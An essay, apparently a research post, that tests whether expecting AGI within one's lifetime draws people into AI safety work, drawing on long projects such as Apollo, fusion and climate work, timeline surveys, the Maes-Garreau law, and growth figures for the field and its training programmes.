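Apollo is a famous example of a project with a near deadline. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the United States to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. NASA and its contractors employed fewer than 50,000 people in 1960 and about 400,000 by the mid-1960s.

The deadline may have helped to attract these people, but so did an enormous budget. The workforce then shrank in the last years before the landing, as the budget fell and engineers finished building the hardware. If the nearness of the landing had mainly determined how many people worked on Apollo, the workforce should have kept growing. The numbers are easier to explain by how many people NASA could pay and how much work remained.

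The two Voyager spacecraft have outlived many of their builders, but those builders didn't have to sign up for a decades-long wait for results. NASA launched both spacecraft in 1977, originally to study Jupiter and Saturn, and both had passed the two planets by 1981. New targets and discoveries then gave scientists reasons to stay, and Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012. Edward Stone, who became the project's chief scientist in 1972, held the job for 50 years.

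The proposed Interstellar Probe would require more patience from the start. One version would take 50 years to travel to 1,000 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so an engineer who was 35 at launch would be 85 at the end. *Opportunities for Astrophysical Science from the Inner and Outer Solar System* (2019) suggests carrying instruments for astronomy, which could produce important results during the long quiet periods on the way. This work would also help maintain technical expertise over the generations of scientists and engineers the mission would need. So its advocates do not expect the prospect of the final destination to satisfy staff for 50 years.

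*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) sets 75 years as the longest that planners might tolerate for a probe's mission to Alpha Centauri, a limit that resembles the lifetime hypothesis. The figure is a compromise between a long career of 50 years and a long life of more than 100, and it also takes account of how long unattended equipment might last. Earlier studies had used 40 or 50 years. The limit rests on an assumption about planners' patience, not on a survey of planners.

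The study's title refers to a different problem, the chance that a faster probe launched later will overtake the first. This is the priority argument applied to space travel, since an engineer could refuse to work on the first probe for this reason no matter how long she expected to live.

*Rigel Exoplanet Geologist* (2022) proposes a robot mission that would take centuries. It contrasts this mission with Apollo and predicts that engineers will be inspired by contributing to a noble, long-term goal and leaving a legacy to later generations. That could be true of some engineers, and the legacy experiments give it a little support, but the proposal has no workforce on which to test the prediction.

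People who run long projects tend to worry about short-term funding. Some projects in astrobiology, the search for life beyond Earth, span several decades, so older scientists have to pass their knowledge on to younger ones. *Cultivating Long-Term Planning, Collaboration, and Mission Continuity in Astrobiology* (2025) warns that funding gaps between missions could reduce the supply of young researchers, and recommends steady support from graduate school until they have permanent jobs. Without it, young researchers may have to leave when their contracts end, even if they are willing to wait decades for results.

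### Climate work has no single date

Climate change is a closer match for AI safety in one way, because people who work on it mainly try to prevent harm. But it is a poor test of the lifetime hypothesis. Some of the harm has already happened, some will happen during the careers of people who are now 25, and some will happen after 2100. Any of these could motivate someone to take a climate job.

The size of the climate workforce is weak evidence of what motivates people to join it. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that renewable energy provided about 7 million jobs worldwide in 2012 and about 16 million in 2023. Those jobs include making and installing solar panels, and many of the people in them may just want a steady wage. Falling prices and government subsidies created jobs whether or not anyone's view of the future changed.

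Scientists' expectations are more informative, though expectations are not motives. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had helped write a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of the 92 who replied, about four in five expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes. The lifetime hypothesis would predict that such people are willing to work on the problem, but so would the priority argument and ordinary concern for others. They may also have become pessimistic only after they began studying the climate, in which case pessimism could not have been their reason for starting.

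Earlier climate scientists are a better test because the serious harm was further away. The meteorologist Jule Charney was 62 in 1979, when he led a panel that estimated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. That doubling was decades away, and he died two years later. But Charney was a distinguished professor with a fascinating problem, so he may not have worked on it for the sake of people in the 2050s.

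To learn more from climate workers, a survey would have to make them choose between present damage, harm in their own lifetimes and harm to later generations as their reason for taking the job, and compare the answers by age. If 60-year-olds cited harm to later generations much more often than 25-year-olds, and were just as likely to have accepted lower pay, that would count against the lifetime hypothesis. If nearly everyone over 60 cited present damage, that would count somewhat in its favour.

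### What people get before the goal arrives

A new doctoral student in fusion receives a stipend within a month, publishes a paper in a year or two and, if all goes well, earns the degree in about five. She can see a plasma reach a higher temperature than it did the year before. She also learns skills that other employers want. Paz-Soldan and colleagues list superconducting magnets, robotics and vacuum engineering among the technologies that fusion shares with other industries, and argue that training in these areas keeps its value "regardless of the rate of progress towards fusion energy".

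This means she can join fusion without making her career depend on when power plants arrive. She will be in the right field if they arrive in 2035, and will still have had an interesting and reasonably secure career if they take until 2090. She may also care about cheap, clean energy, but she doesn't need to care enough to give up everything else for it.

Early AI safety offered much less. In the 2000s there were very few paid jobs, hardly any professors who could supervise a thesis on it and few journals that would publish the result. Researchers could not easily test their ideas because the systems they worried about did not exist. Someone who turned down a good software job to work on AI safety in 2005 got little in return apart from intellectual interest, the company of a few like-minded people and the hope of affecting the outcome. Their motivation had to depend more on that hope than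 a fusion researcher's does.

Fusion and particle physics have found recruits for decades, which counts against the strong form of the lifetime hypothesis. This doesn't show that a distant goal attracts people by itself, since a plasma physicist could enjoy a 40-year career without thinking much about power plants. EUROfusion's difficulty in keeping engineers suggests that the goal often fails to outweigh a better offer, though we don't know whether a nearer goal would do better.

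The comparison counts the people in each field, but it would be more useful if it measured what they gave up. Suppose two equally qualified engineers could earn $150,000 in industry. One takes a fusion job at $140,000 and the other takes an AI safety job at $70,000. The second gives up eight times as much each year, so her choice is better evidence of her commitment to the goal. If she didn't expect AGI until 2090, her choice would be strong evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, while the fusion engineer might just prefer the work.

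### When the expected date slips

A sudden delay should be the best natural test. If a project's completion date moved back 20 years and nothing else changed, we could compare how many people applied before and after. But a long delay usually changes the budget and the number of jobs too.

In 1993, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas. American physicists had to wait until 2009 for the Large Hadron Collider, a less powerful machine in another country, to begin operating. The physicist Florencia Canelli started a doctorate at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, a few years after the cancellation. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) recalls a sense of loss that lingered for years, especially among senior physicists. But to young researchers the field "still seemed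 full of life", because experiments were running and people were making discoveries.

This is almost the reverse of what we might expect if only lifespan mattered, though the young may have minded less because they had plenty of time to wait for another machine. But Canelli describes a laboratory where there was still interesting work to do, and she writes that she understood the damage to the field's long-term plans only later. Her account is also one person's memory, from someone who stayed. A fall in the number of new particle physicists after 1993 would not settle the question either, because the cancellation destroyed jobs as well as delaying discoveries.

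ITER is a cleaner case because its managers delayed the project without cancelling it. In 2024, they moved the start of deuterium-tritium operation from 2035 to 2039. The continued growth of private fusion companies is poor evidence of the delay's effect, because those companies have their own reactors and schedules. A better test would compare applications to ITER-related doctorates before and after the announcement with applications in a similar field, such as accelerator physics.

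Even then, a four-year delay is too short to tell us much about the lifetime hypothesis. Someone who is 25 in 2026 will be 34 in 2035 and 38 in 2039. The delay moves the result beyond a typical lifetime only for people who are already old, and hardly any of them apply for doctorates. Researchers could instead check whether physicists in their late fifties and sixties moved to other projects after the announcement or retired earlier than planned. The priority argument gives these physicists no special reason to do either, provided that somebody can take over their work.

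### Hoping to see a success and fearing a disaster

The lifetime hypothesis predicts that people will lose interest in an outcome if they expect to die before it happens, but the reason depends on whether they would like to see it. They would miss something good if the outcome were fusion power, a new particle or pictures from another star, whereas they would escape the danger if it were a disaster.

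We can therefore learn little from the collider surveys about a person who fears being killed by AI. Young physicists want to be there when the machine is switched on, and they may feel cheated if that happens after they retire. Someone in AI safety who learned that the danger would only arrive in 2120 might be relieved. We can't predict from the surveys whether she would then move to other work or continue because she cared about the people who would be alive at that time.

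Trying to prevent something also gives people less to look forward to. A fusion scientist will know whether the reactor works, but success in AI safety may go unnoticed. People motivated mainly by seeing a clear success may therefore be less interested in AI safety than in fusion, even if they expect both results in 2040.

Nuclear waste is a closer parallel, because engineers are trying to prevent harm that could occur long after they die. Finland has built an underground repository, Onkalo, to keep spent fuel away from people for about 100,000 years, and geologists and engineers have spent much of their careers on it. So people will work to prevent a disaster they could not live to see, at least when it is an ordinary paid job. Finnish law also requires the nuclear industry to deal with its waste now, whenever the harm might occur. A recruit who expects AGI in 2120 has no comparable deadline,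 and whether she can make a career of preparing for it depends a good deal on whether someone will pay her to start now.

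## What people in AI safety believe about dates, and what that can show

Hardly any leaders in AI safety today expect AGI to take until 2120. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees when they expected AGI, and published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and 73% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier.

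The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each of them better and more cheaply than people, even if companies were not using it yet. Many of those jobs are manual, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey considered only non-physical work, and their median year was still 2050, 17 years later than the safety leaders'.

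These answers are little use for testing the lifetime hypothesis, because nobody gave a year after 2045. Someone who is 60 in 2026 will be 67 in 2033 and 79 in 2045, so almost every respondent could expect to live to their own date. To learn whether people will work on something they expect to happen after their death, we would need to find some who expect that. (A few respondents may think it quite possible. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would take until after 2195. But the summit's organisers asked only for the years by which AGI had a 25% and a 50% chance.)

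Respondents also estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, with a median of 25%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

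The date when respondents expected AGI made more difference when the organisers asked which problems deserved more resources. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more.

A later date may weaken motivation, but this result has other possible explanations. The "later" group expected AGI between 2033 and 2045, when most of them should still be alive. They may have thought that a few extra years would let existing researchers make enough progress, which would be a version of the priority argument. Some may also have read the question as asking how to divide a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize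 power.

Several people objected to the sample when the results came out. One guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. This critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, recommended memos promoting those ideas, and then reported that everybody agreed. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed five groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented.

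The complaint about the memos matters more for the questions on resources than for the one on dates. The bigger problem for the question on dates is that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to worry about it, and so less likely to lead AI safety organisations. People who worry about the harm AI does today but doubt that AGI is near often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would go to a summit on existential security.

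### What other AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers has less of this problem. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025). They paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AGI would have no special reason to reply. Only about 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

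Their answers depended heavily on the question. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they were almost 70 years apart, but the questions also differed in other ways. The respondents who considered occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only those who considered tasks had read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

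The format of the question affected the answers even when the definition was identical. Half the researchers asked about tasks gave a year for each listed probability, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. The other half gave a probability for each listed year, and their answers put it 34 years away, in 2057.

This is a problem for the lifetime hypothesis as well as for forecasting. Depending on how the question is worded, a researcher who was 40 in 2023 may expect AGI in 2040, when she would be 57, in 2057, when she would be 74, or in 2116, when she would be 133. If her willingness to work on AI safety depended on that belief, it would be strange for the belief to change so easily with the wording. Perhaps most researchers have no settled view on whether they will live to see AGI, and would have to form one before it could affect their careers.

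The survey is also three years old. The 50% date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and researchers would probably give even earlier dates now. Newer forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest task, measured by the time a person would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which tests AI models, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. So the gap between 2033 and 2047 probably comes partly from when the surveys were done and only partly from a real difference between safety leaders and other researchers.

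### Do earlier dates go with more support for safety work?

In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues do not report whether those who expected human-level AI sooner were more likely to think so. They published their anonymised data, and several hundred people probably answered both questions, so another researcher could check.

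They do report how the two averages changed across three surveys:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of AI doing every task | Wait | Wanted a higher priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 70% |

Support rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected wait shortened by seven years. It rose by only two points between 2022 and 2023, when the wait shortened by 14 years. If nearer dates were the main source of support, most of the increase should have come in the second period. There is no sign in these figures that dates drive support, but the comparison is crude because different people answered each time, only 167 of them answered the question about safety in 2016, and much else changed over those years.

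In 2023, the researchers also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but the researchers did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. A recruiter who persuaded such people that the problem was serious would still have to persuade them that it was worth working on now.

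*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to asking about dates and motivation together. The survey's 111 participants, mostly academics in machine learning, rated their agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the participants, 42% agreed. Academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86.

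The gap is large, but safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. Most of them had come through a single fellowship programme, and the group's averages are consistent with only seven people answering. The statement also combines two claims, so someone could reject it because she expects AGI in 2030, or because she expects it in 2130 and thinks that is still worth worrying about. The lifetime hypothesis concerns people who reject it for the second reason, and we can't tell from the answers how many did. Field also asked about AGI dates, but only about when participants *wanted* people to build it.

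Forty-two percent of respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as terrorists using existing AI. Still, thinking that AGI was remote did not stop them from saying that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

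Field also tested whether reading could change participants' opinions. Each participant read one of four texts, including part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario, and a news article that did not mention AGI. None of the texts had a clear effect, but only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large difference.

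The obvious alternative is to ask people in AI safety why they joined. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them when human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, what the field should do and what mistakes it had made. The questions did not cover why the experts had chosen this work. McLean also warns that all of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody from MIRI was available.

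Even a survey that asked people why they joined would depend on their memory and self-knowledge. Someone who joined in 2016 because she liked the mathematics, and now expects AGI in 2032, might sincerely remember joining because of the danger. Shlegeris's statement about his 30% threshold is also a self-report, with the same limits.

### How a field can fill up with people who expect AGI soon

Suppose that 1,000 students hear about AI safety, and half of them expect AGI soon while the other half expect it much later. If 4% of the first group and 1% of the second join the field, it gains 20 people with short timelines and 5 with long ones. Because of this selection effect, 80% of the new members have short timelines, even though none of the students changed their mind.

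In this example, students with short timelines were four times as likely to join. But we know that only because the example began with all 1,000 students. Somebody who surveyed only the 25 members would learn that 20 had short timelines and 5 had long ones, and there are other ways to end up with those numbers.

Perhaps 800 of the 1,000 students already expected AGI soon, and 2.5% of each group joined. That also gives 20 members with short timelines and 5 with long ones, even though timelines had no effect on who joined. Or perhaps the students were evenly divided and 2.5% of each group joined, so 12 or 13 of the new members had long timelines. If seven or eight of them later adopted their colleagues' view, the split would again be 20 to 5. This last possibility is quite realistic, because people who work in AI safety spend a lot of time with others who expect AGI soon.

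Surveying all 1,000 students before any of them joined would help, but something other than their timelines might still explain who joined. Suppose 500 of them study computer science, and 400 of those expect AGI soon, compared with 100 of the other 500. Now suppose 5% of the computer science students join whatever their timelines, because they have the right skills, and nobody else joins. The field gets 20 of the 400 computer science students with short timelines and 5 of the 100 with long ones. Across all 1,000 students, 4% of those with short timelines have joined and 1% of those with long timelines, just as in the first example. But persuading every student that AGI was near would not have added any members.

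Even if people's timelines did affect whether they joined, either the lifetime hypothesis or the priority argument could explain the 4% and the 1%. To distinguish between them, an organisation that runs introductory courses could record every applicant's age and timeline, then find out a few years later who was working in the field. It could then check whether long timelines had put off older applicants more than younger ones.

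The 5 members with long timelines might be the most useful to interview. They joined despite expecting a long wait, and some may not expect to see the outcome at all. The summit survey included nobody like them. Such people could be rare in AI safety, or they could seldom become leaders, or the organisers may simply not have invited them.

The gap between the summit's median of 2033 and the later dates in other surveys could therefore have several explanations. Short timelines may attract people to AI safety, working in the field may change people's minds, or people who follow AI closely may both forecast early dates and take safety jobs. The safety leaders could also be right about AGI, which no survey of opinions can settle.

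### Do people expect AGI in time to see it?

People's motives might also affect their forecasts. Someone who badly wants to see AGI may be too ready to believe it will arrive in their lifetime. If so, a group of people with short timelines could consist largely of people who already wanted to see the outcome when they made their forecasts.

The writer Kevin Kelly, who named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, describes it in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers and expected the technology to arrive just before they were due to die. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of this kind and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every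 predictor. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

Kelly's version of the law is weaker than what Maes observed. It holds that most *favourable* predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, not necessarily near the end of it. His own evidence for it is thin. He gathered predictions of the "Singularity", the moment when superhuman AI transforms the world beyond anything we can imagine, and found that in only about half the cases would the predictor live to see it, even on the generous assumption that everybody lives to 100.

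Kelly also suggests an explanation other than hope, which is that people find it hard to picture the world after their death, so they expect the events they can picture to happen before it. Voşki's evidence that people struggle to imagine more than 10 to 20 years ahead makes this plausible, though that limit would apply at any age.

If people expect AGI at the end of their own lives, forecasts should depend strongly on age. A 30-year-old should expect to wait about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these. Only 12 (22%) put human-level AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly from 30 years before that date to 30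 years after it, about 18% would fall that close by chance.

An earlier version of the analysis, in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, used only one prediction per person and found that 6 of 37 fell within five years of the person's expected death. Sotala also checked Kelly's weaker claim, assuming everyone would live to 80, and found that 19 of 46 people expected AI within their own lifetimes and 27 did not.

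Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern. More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. One explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but leaves time to retire before anyone can show that the prediction was wrong. If so, the end of a career may matter more than death, as in the collider surveys.

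This habit can look like wishful thinking about one's lifespan. If everybody says "20 years", 30-year-olds are predicting AI for when they are 50, and 75-year-olds for when they are 95. Nearly all the young people will seem to have chosen a date within their own lifetimes, though they gave the same answer as older people who do not expect to live to see it.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later showed that one of the study's conclusions, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The test of the Maes-Garreau law does not depend on that comparison.

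Two later checks also found no evidence of the law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted waiting time in a later version of the same collection. The law would predict a strongly negative correlation. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared researchers by years in the field and found no significant difference in when they expected human-level AI. Years in the field are a rough guide to age, and the comparison covered about 200 people, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a pattern as strong as the one Maes described.

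AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for mind uploading. Copying a mind into a computer could directly save the predictor from death, whereas human-level AI by itself would not. Maes may have been right about the colleagues she studied, and others wrong to extend her observation to AGI forecasts.

Selection in who makes public predictions probably distorts them more than the wish to survive does. A reader of Armstrong's analysis remarked that people are more likely to talk about AI timelines in public if they think timelines are short. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, treats this selection as a worse problem than the Maes-Garreau law. A collection of published forecasts would then lean towards early dates even if every forecaster were honest and had no personal hopes.

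The safety leaders' answers do not fit the strict form of the law either. A 30-year-old who placed AGI at the end of her life would have said about 2075, but the latest answer was 2045. The wish to survive would also bias many of these people toward later dates. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at one in four, and someone who fears that AGI will kill her has reason to hope it comes late. If wishful thinking does affect their forecasts, it more likely comes from wanting their own work to matter. Someone who gave up another career for AI safety may not want to believe that she started 50 years too early.

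## How AI safety grew as forecasts shortened

If people join AI safety because they expect AGI soon, the field should have grown faster once forecasts shortened. The field has grown a lot since 2022, and forecasts have become much shorter. But new research groups were already forming quickly before most AI researchers shortened their forecasts, and several other things that attract people to the field changed at about the same time.

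### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the equivalent in part-time work. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy.

The count covers 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, found through web searches and an AI research tool. It includes the year each one started and an estimate, made after visiting its website, of how many of its staff worked on AI safety. Based on curves fitted to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff grew 21% a year and the number of technical organisations grew 24% a year. A straight line fitted the non-technical totals well, although growth sped up around 2023.

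An earlier count by the same person found about 400 FTEs in 2022. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, almost twice the fitted rate. The rates differ mainly because the fitted one leaves out non-technical work, which grew from 100 FTEs to 500, or 71% a year. Technical FTEs only doubled, from 300 to 600, or 26% a year. The fitted curve also covers the slower years after 2010.

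Some of the 40% probably comes from better counting. Non-technical organisations that already existed by the end of 2022 have about 290 FTEs on the 2025 list, nearly three times the non-technical total in the earlier count. They may have hired very quickly, but the first count seems likely to have missed some of them. One reader noticed a similar gap in the technical figures for 2016, where the old data showed fewer than 50 people and the new data more than 100.

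A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley raised the more basic objection that the list counts employees of AI safety organisations, not people who do AI safety work. Many academics do such work without calling it that, and many Chinese groups were missing. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while the list gave 10. The list also overcounts in places. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs were relevant, and Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

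These errors affect the growth rate less than the total if they stayed about the same size each year, but they may not have. If machine learning professors have been turning to safety problems without joining a safety organisation, the field has grown faster than the list has.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable list for 2026, only round numbers. BlueDot, a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety, estimates in *Startup studio* that about 2,000 people work in the field full-time, and sets a goal of 100,000 by 2030. In October 2026, the description of a BlueDot podcast episode mentioned "something like two to three thousand people". *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range from 1,100 to a few thousand.

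The 2025 count of 1,100 and the higher BlueDot figure of 2,500 probably measure different things, since BlueDot's figure, given on a podcast, covers everyone working full time on "trying to make AI go well". If they did measure the same thing, the field would have more than doubled in 13 months. The difference between them should not be attributed to shorter timelines.

### Which came first

The 2025 list gives a starting year for every technical group, so we can compare the rate at which new groups appeared with the dates that AI researchers gave in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. (The table counts Apart Research once.)

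| Period | New technical groups | Forecasts and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 11 | In 2016, researchers give AI a 50% chance of doing every task by 2061 |
| 2020 | 3 | |
| 2021 | 9 | |
| 2022 | 14 | Researchers' date is still 2060; OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' date falls to 2047 |
| 2024 | 15 | |
| 2025, to September | 5 | Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI can do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2027 |

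More than twice as many technical AI safety groups started from 2020 to 2022 as in the previous ten years. Nearly all of them must have started before ChatGPT came out and before the average researcher's forecast shortened by 13 years. After the forecast shortened, new groups appeared at about the same rate as in 2022.

The list undercounts groups from the early years, because its compiler, working in 2025, could easily have missed some that had already closed. It also counts a single researcher as one group, the same as a government institute. But neither problem would produce a jump specifically in 2021 and 2022.

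A better objection is that the founders of these groups were not average AI researchers. They followed the field closely, and some may have shortened their own timelines after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. If so, forecasts shortened first among the people who mattered. To check this, we would need to know what the founders believed in 2019 and 2021, and their memories would not be very reliable now.

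Non-technical work better fits the idea that shorter forecasts drew people into AI safety, because its growth sped up around 2023, just as researchers' forecasts shortened. But governments also began hiring around then. The European AI Office, which started in 2024, has 50 of the non-technical FTEs on the list, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which started in 2023, has 25. Those jobs exist because governments decided to pay for them, and a lawyer may take one without any view about when AGI will arrive.

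Forecasts have kept moving since. According to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median estimate in November 2023 was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, or about 2036. In January 2025 she wrote that progress on tasks that take experts several hours had been almost twice as fast as she expected. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. He now gives 2040 for "full automation", according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If each such change brought more people into AI safety, the number of applicants should rise before the number of organisations does.

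### Applications to MATS and BlueDot

MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. The number of people who apply is a better measure of interest than the number employed, because it depends less on how many posts there is money for. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the completed applications for five rounds:

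| Fellowship | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2025 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

More people apply for the summer, so it makes sense to compare only summers. Applications rose by 23% between 2024 and 2025 and by 52% between 2025 and 2026. Kidd (2025) gave a higher figure of 70% a year in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* in September 2025. He may have counted everyone who began an application, or averaged over more years.

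MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, but only 4.3% of those who began an application in summer 2025. As a programme rejects more people each year, more of them reapply, so the total can rise even if the number of interested newcomers does not.

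Interest in BlueDot's courses has grown faster still. Kidd cited a BlueDot staff member's figure that applications were growing 4.7-fold a year. BlueDot's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, with the total passing 10,000 in 2026. But in 2025 BlueDot also began running its courses every month, and a free online course that starts every month will attract people who would have forgotten about one starting six months later.

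The MATS figures show that interest kept rising while forecasts shortened, but we can't conclude that one caused the other, because nearly everything else about AI also became more prominent over the same two years. If MATS published applicants' timelines by round, we could check whether the extra applicants in 2026 mostly expected AGI soon, which is what we would see if shorter timelines had brought them in.

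### The surge of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the post soon had more than 115 million views, and that he left two months before his shares would have started to vest. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days, and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

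A warning about extinction set off the surge, not a new forecast. Researchers had quit over safety before without much public reaction. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that this resignation spread because events earlier in the year had already made people uneasy. His examples are an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and an OpenAI breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On this account, people had seen what AI could do and were ready to believe a warning that it was dangerous. Dates were still part of the discussion, since Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence very soon, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

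We don't yet know whether the attention produced any recruits. The 2,210 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 did so months earlier, and applications for its winter 2027 fellowship closed on 6 September, three days before Coxon's post. Another programme, the MATS Residency, took applications from 25 August to 31 October, which includes the weeks after the post, but MATS does not appear to have released any figures.

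When it does, a rise after 9 September will be hard to interpret, because people tend to apply just before a deadline. BlueDot's monthly courses would give a clearer comparison. If applications in October were far above those in August and stayed high into the new year, the surge would have led to more than a week of reading about AI. Most of the new applicants would still be starting a course, so it would take a year or two to learn how many changed careers.

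### What else changed

Funding is the most obvious alternative to shorter forecasts as an explanation for the growth. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and an organisation with five times as much money can teach and hire more people whatever anyone believes about AGI. Counting applicants instead of people taught or hired removes only part of this effect, because people also apply to a fellowship when they know it can lead to funded jobs. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity courses at the same price, so if a striking AI forecast raised applications for its AI courses but not for its biosecurity courses, its finances could not explain the difference.

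Salaries have become respectable too. Kidd collected pay figures from the 2019 to 2023 tax returns of American non-profits in AI safety and effective altruism. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000, though the returns only cover officers and better-paid employees, mostly those earning over $100,000. For many people such a job is no longer much of a sacrifice. To separate the effect of pay from that of shorter forecasts, we could compare organisations that raised salaries at different times. Everyone sees the same forecasts in the same month, so if applications rise only where pay has just gone up, the pay is responsible. MATS raised its monthly stipend from $5,000 for autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027, but it also made the fellowship two weeks longer, so even this small test would not isolate the effect of pay.

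The effect of visible AI abilities is much harder to separate from the effect of shorter forecasts. When a company releases an impressive model, people revise their forecasts and also find it easier to imagine what could go wrong. We would need cases where only one of these happened. One would be a widely read forecast published in a month without major AI releases, which would change when people expect advanced AI without showing them a new ability. Another would be an impressive demonstration that forecasters had already predicted, since it would make the risks easier to imagine without changing the forecasts.

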